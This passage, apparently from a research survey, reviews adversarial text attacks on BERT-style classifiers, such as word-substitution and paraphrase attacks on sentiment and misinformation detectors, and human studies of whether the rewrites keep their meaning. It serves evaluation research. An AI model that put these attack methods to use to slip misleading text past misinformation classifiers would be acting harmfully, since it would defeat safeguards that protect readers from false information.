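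They also warn against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. The small human study of the GAN attack asked about similarity. Even on the question about meaning, only about five of the ten judges on average chose the most common answer.

Morris and colleagues then looked for automatic thresholds that matched these judgments. They used the ratings of word pairs to raise the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. They used the ratings of whole passages to set a minimum of 0.98 between sentence vectors from a version of BERT trained to measure similarity. They also added a grammar checker but left TextFooler's search unchanged.

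| | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TextFooler's constraints | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, stricter constraints | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler's constraints | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, stricter constraints | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |

The word threshold caused most of the drop. Without it, the success rate on Yelp rose back to 74.6%, although every rewrite still had a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. Without the sentence threshold, the success rate rose only to 22.9%. Sentence-level attacks can't use the word threshold because their rewrites have no fixed pairs of old and new words. They have to rely on sentence similarity, which seems to let many poor substitutions through in long reviews. In a short sentence, the same 0.98 threshold might reject good paraphrases that change most of the words.

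The survey in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* covered more attacks. It used sentiment examples of up to 50 words, with rewrites that had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Participants first saw originals and rewrites mixed together, labelled their sentiment and guessed whether a computer had altered them. Later they saw each original paired with its rewrite and rated whether the rewrite kept the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The average rating was 2.11, close to 2 ("somehow"). The table gives the overall results and those for four of the nine attacks.

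| Texts | Correct label | Meaning kept (1–4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| All rewrites | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 55.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA (a genetic algorithm) | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |

BAE and CLARE take their substitutes from a language model that predicts which words fit the context. Readers found most of TextFooler's rewrites suspicious, and fewer of those from BAE and CLARE. But they labeled TextFooler's rewrites correctly almost as often as the originals, and the BAE and CLARE rewrites only slightly more often than chance. How good an attack looks therefore depends on whether a paper reports suspicion or label accuracy.

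Readers also disagreed with the official label for 11.2% of originals, so not every disagreement about a rewrite means that its label changed. Suppose a share $v$ of rewrites keep their true label and readers make the same proportion of mistakes on every text. Then

$$0.719 = 0.888\,v + 0.112\,(1 - v),$$

which gives $v \approx 0.78$. On these assumptions, about 22% of the rewrites changed their true label, not the 28% that the raw figure suggests.

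Readers in the survey were asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar. Suspicion was 44.6% when the answer was "yes" and 73.0% when it was "no", which suggests that readers suspected ungrammatical texts more often. The survey's conclusion that grammatical errors did not make readers more suspicious is therefore doubtful.

### High automatic scores, low human ones

A 2024 competition is the clearest case of automatic scores failing. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how six teams attacked classifiers that detect misinformation. The official score multiplied attack success by two similarity scores, one for characters and one for meaning. BLEURT, a model that estimates how close two texts are, produced the meaning score.

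The organisers then had people check 100 successful rewrites from each team. They chose the fact-checking task, where a classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim, because small edits can change both the meaning and the correct label. One participant and one organiser sorted each rewrite into "preserves the meaning", "changes the meaning" or "no sense", and a third person settled disagreements.

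In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, only 11% of the rewrites kept their meaning, although the automatic scores for meaning ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. The share was lower in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter et al., 2025), where people found that 7% of the rewrites kept the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all of these rewrites targeted one classifier. On the fact-checking task, the attack had a 100% success rate against that classifier and an average BLEURT score of 0.84.

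The OpenFact team checked some of its own rewrites and found that about half introduced false information, such as changing "professional athlete" to "professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, for instance by saying that the film *Grease* had a soundtrack when the original said it did not. If such an edit changes whether the evidence supports the claim, the classifier should change its answer.

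The team suspects that averaging hides these changes, because BLEURT scored long texts sentence by sentence. If five of six sentences are unchanged and score 1, and the sixth scores 0.2, the average is still 0.87. Fazla and colleagues blame the language model that supplied their substitutes, which proposes words that fit the context, including antonyms. They also suspect that deleting words caused much of the nonsense.

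Other teams did better. The organisers' *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* lists 318 rewrites that kept the meaning, 246 that changed it and 116 that made no sense, so 47% kept it. These add up to 680, not the 600 in the overview. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Automatic scores can also be too low. The team that replaced letters with look-alikes, such as "l" with "1", came last in the automatic ranking but did well with human judges.

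### Human checks of sentence-level rewrites

These three human studies tested mostly word substitutions, with some deletions and character changes, so their percentages don't apply to whole-sentence rewrites. A sentence-level generator can keep a sentence coherent where a word swap would break it, but it can also more easily drop or add information.

The OpenFact team's automatic tests include one sentence-level attack, SCPN, which did poorly on long texts. It fooled BERT on 92% of news articles, but the rewrites had an average BLEURT score of 0.08 and a character similarity of 0.02. Scores that low would be expected if a single sentence had replaced a whole article. On the shorter fact-checking texts, SCPN succeeded 90% of the time with a BLEURT score of 0.29.

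The human checks of sentence-level attacks are uneven across the three search spaces.

| Search space | Attack | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | SEAs | same meaning | an acceptable rewrite for 36% of visual questions and 26% of sentiment examples |
| Paraphrases | SCPN | same label | 77.1% and 51.5% of successful SST rewrites, in two studies |
| Paraphrases | MAYA, with word changes | same label | 84% on SST-2, 53.5% on Yelp |
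| Paraphrases | TPRL | same label | 72% on SST-2 |
| GAN latent space | Zhao, Dua and Singh's attack | similar to the original | 81% and 58%, for two classifiers, from 20 sentence pairs |
| Learned distribution | S2B2-Attack | no human check | – |

Moraffah and Liu report only automatic measures for S2B2-Attack. They describe their published examples as similar in meaning, grammatical and fluent, but eight examples are too few to show how often this holds. SPARTA is the most similar method with any human check. About a third of its accepted rewrites were invalid, but that share may not apply to S2B2-Attack.

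The 2025 and 2026 studies of rewrites by language models also don't establish whether the rewrites keep the original meaning. Q-FAKER kept half of each text unchanged, the raters of Llama 3.3's accounts saw only short summaries of the originals, and nobody rated GPT-4o's successful rewrites of political claims.

### Correcting success rates for validity

Where people have checked an attack's successful rewrites, multiplying the share of examples it breaks by the share of those rewrites that are valid gives a rough estimate of the real errors. In the tests by Iyyer and colleagues, SCPN broke 41.8% of SST examples and 77.1% of its successful rewrites were valid, which gives about 32%. Back-translation broke 20.2%, and 68.1% of its successful rewrites were valid, which gives about 14%. On the sentence pairs of SICK, the corrected figures are about 26% for SCPN and 17% for back-translation, so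 SCPN still leads on both datasets.

The product is approximate because one percentage is a share of examples and the other is a share of rewrites. An example counts as broken if at least one of its ten paraphrases fools the classifier, but the judges assessed a random sample of successful rewrites. An example with several successful rewrites is more likely to have at least one that is valid. If every broken example had two successful rewrites, and their validity were independent, about 95% of broken examples would have at least one valid rewrite, and SCPN's corrected figure would be nearly 40%. The 32% is closer to the success rate of an attacker who picks one successful rewrite at random and submits it without checking its meaning.

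Mistakes by the judges also affect these figures. If the judges misread as many sentences as the participants in the 378-person survey did, SCPN's true validity would be about 85% and its corrected figure about 36%. The figures also have a sampling error of a few points.

In other cases, correcting for validity changes the ranking. In Kassem and Saad's tests, the smaller BERT classifier mislabelled 69% of StyleAdv's rewrites and 65% of TPRL's. Multiplying these rates by the share of rewrites that annotators judged valid on SST-2 gives about 22% for StyleAdv and 47% for TPRL. The exact values are uncertain because the mislabelling rates are averages over several datasets and the validity shares come from only one, but the gap is large.

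S2B2-Attack's lead can't be corrected this way without a measure of how many of its rewrites are valid. Against BERT, S2B2-Attack succeeded on 81.2% of AG News items and MAYA-score on 75.2%. If 80% of MAYA-score's rewrites were valid, S2B2-Attack would need more than 74% of its own to be valid to stay ahead. Under the same assumption, the minimum is about 70% on IMDB and 63% on Yelp.
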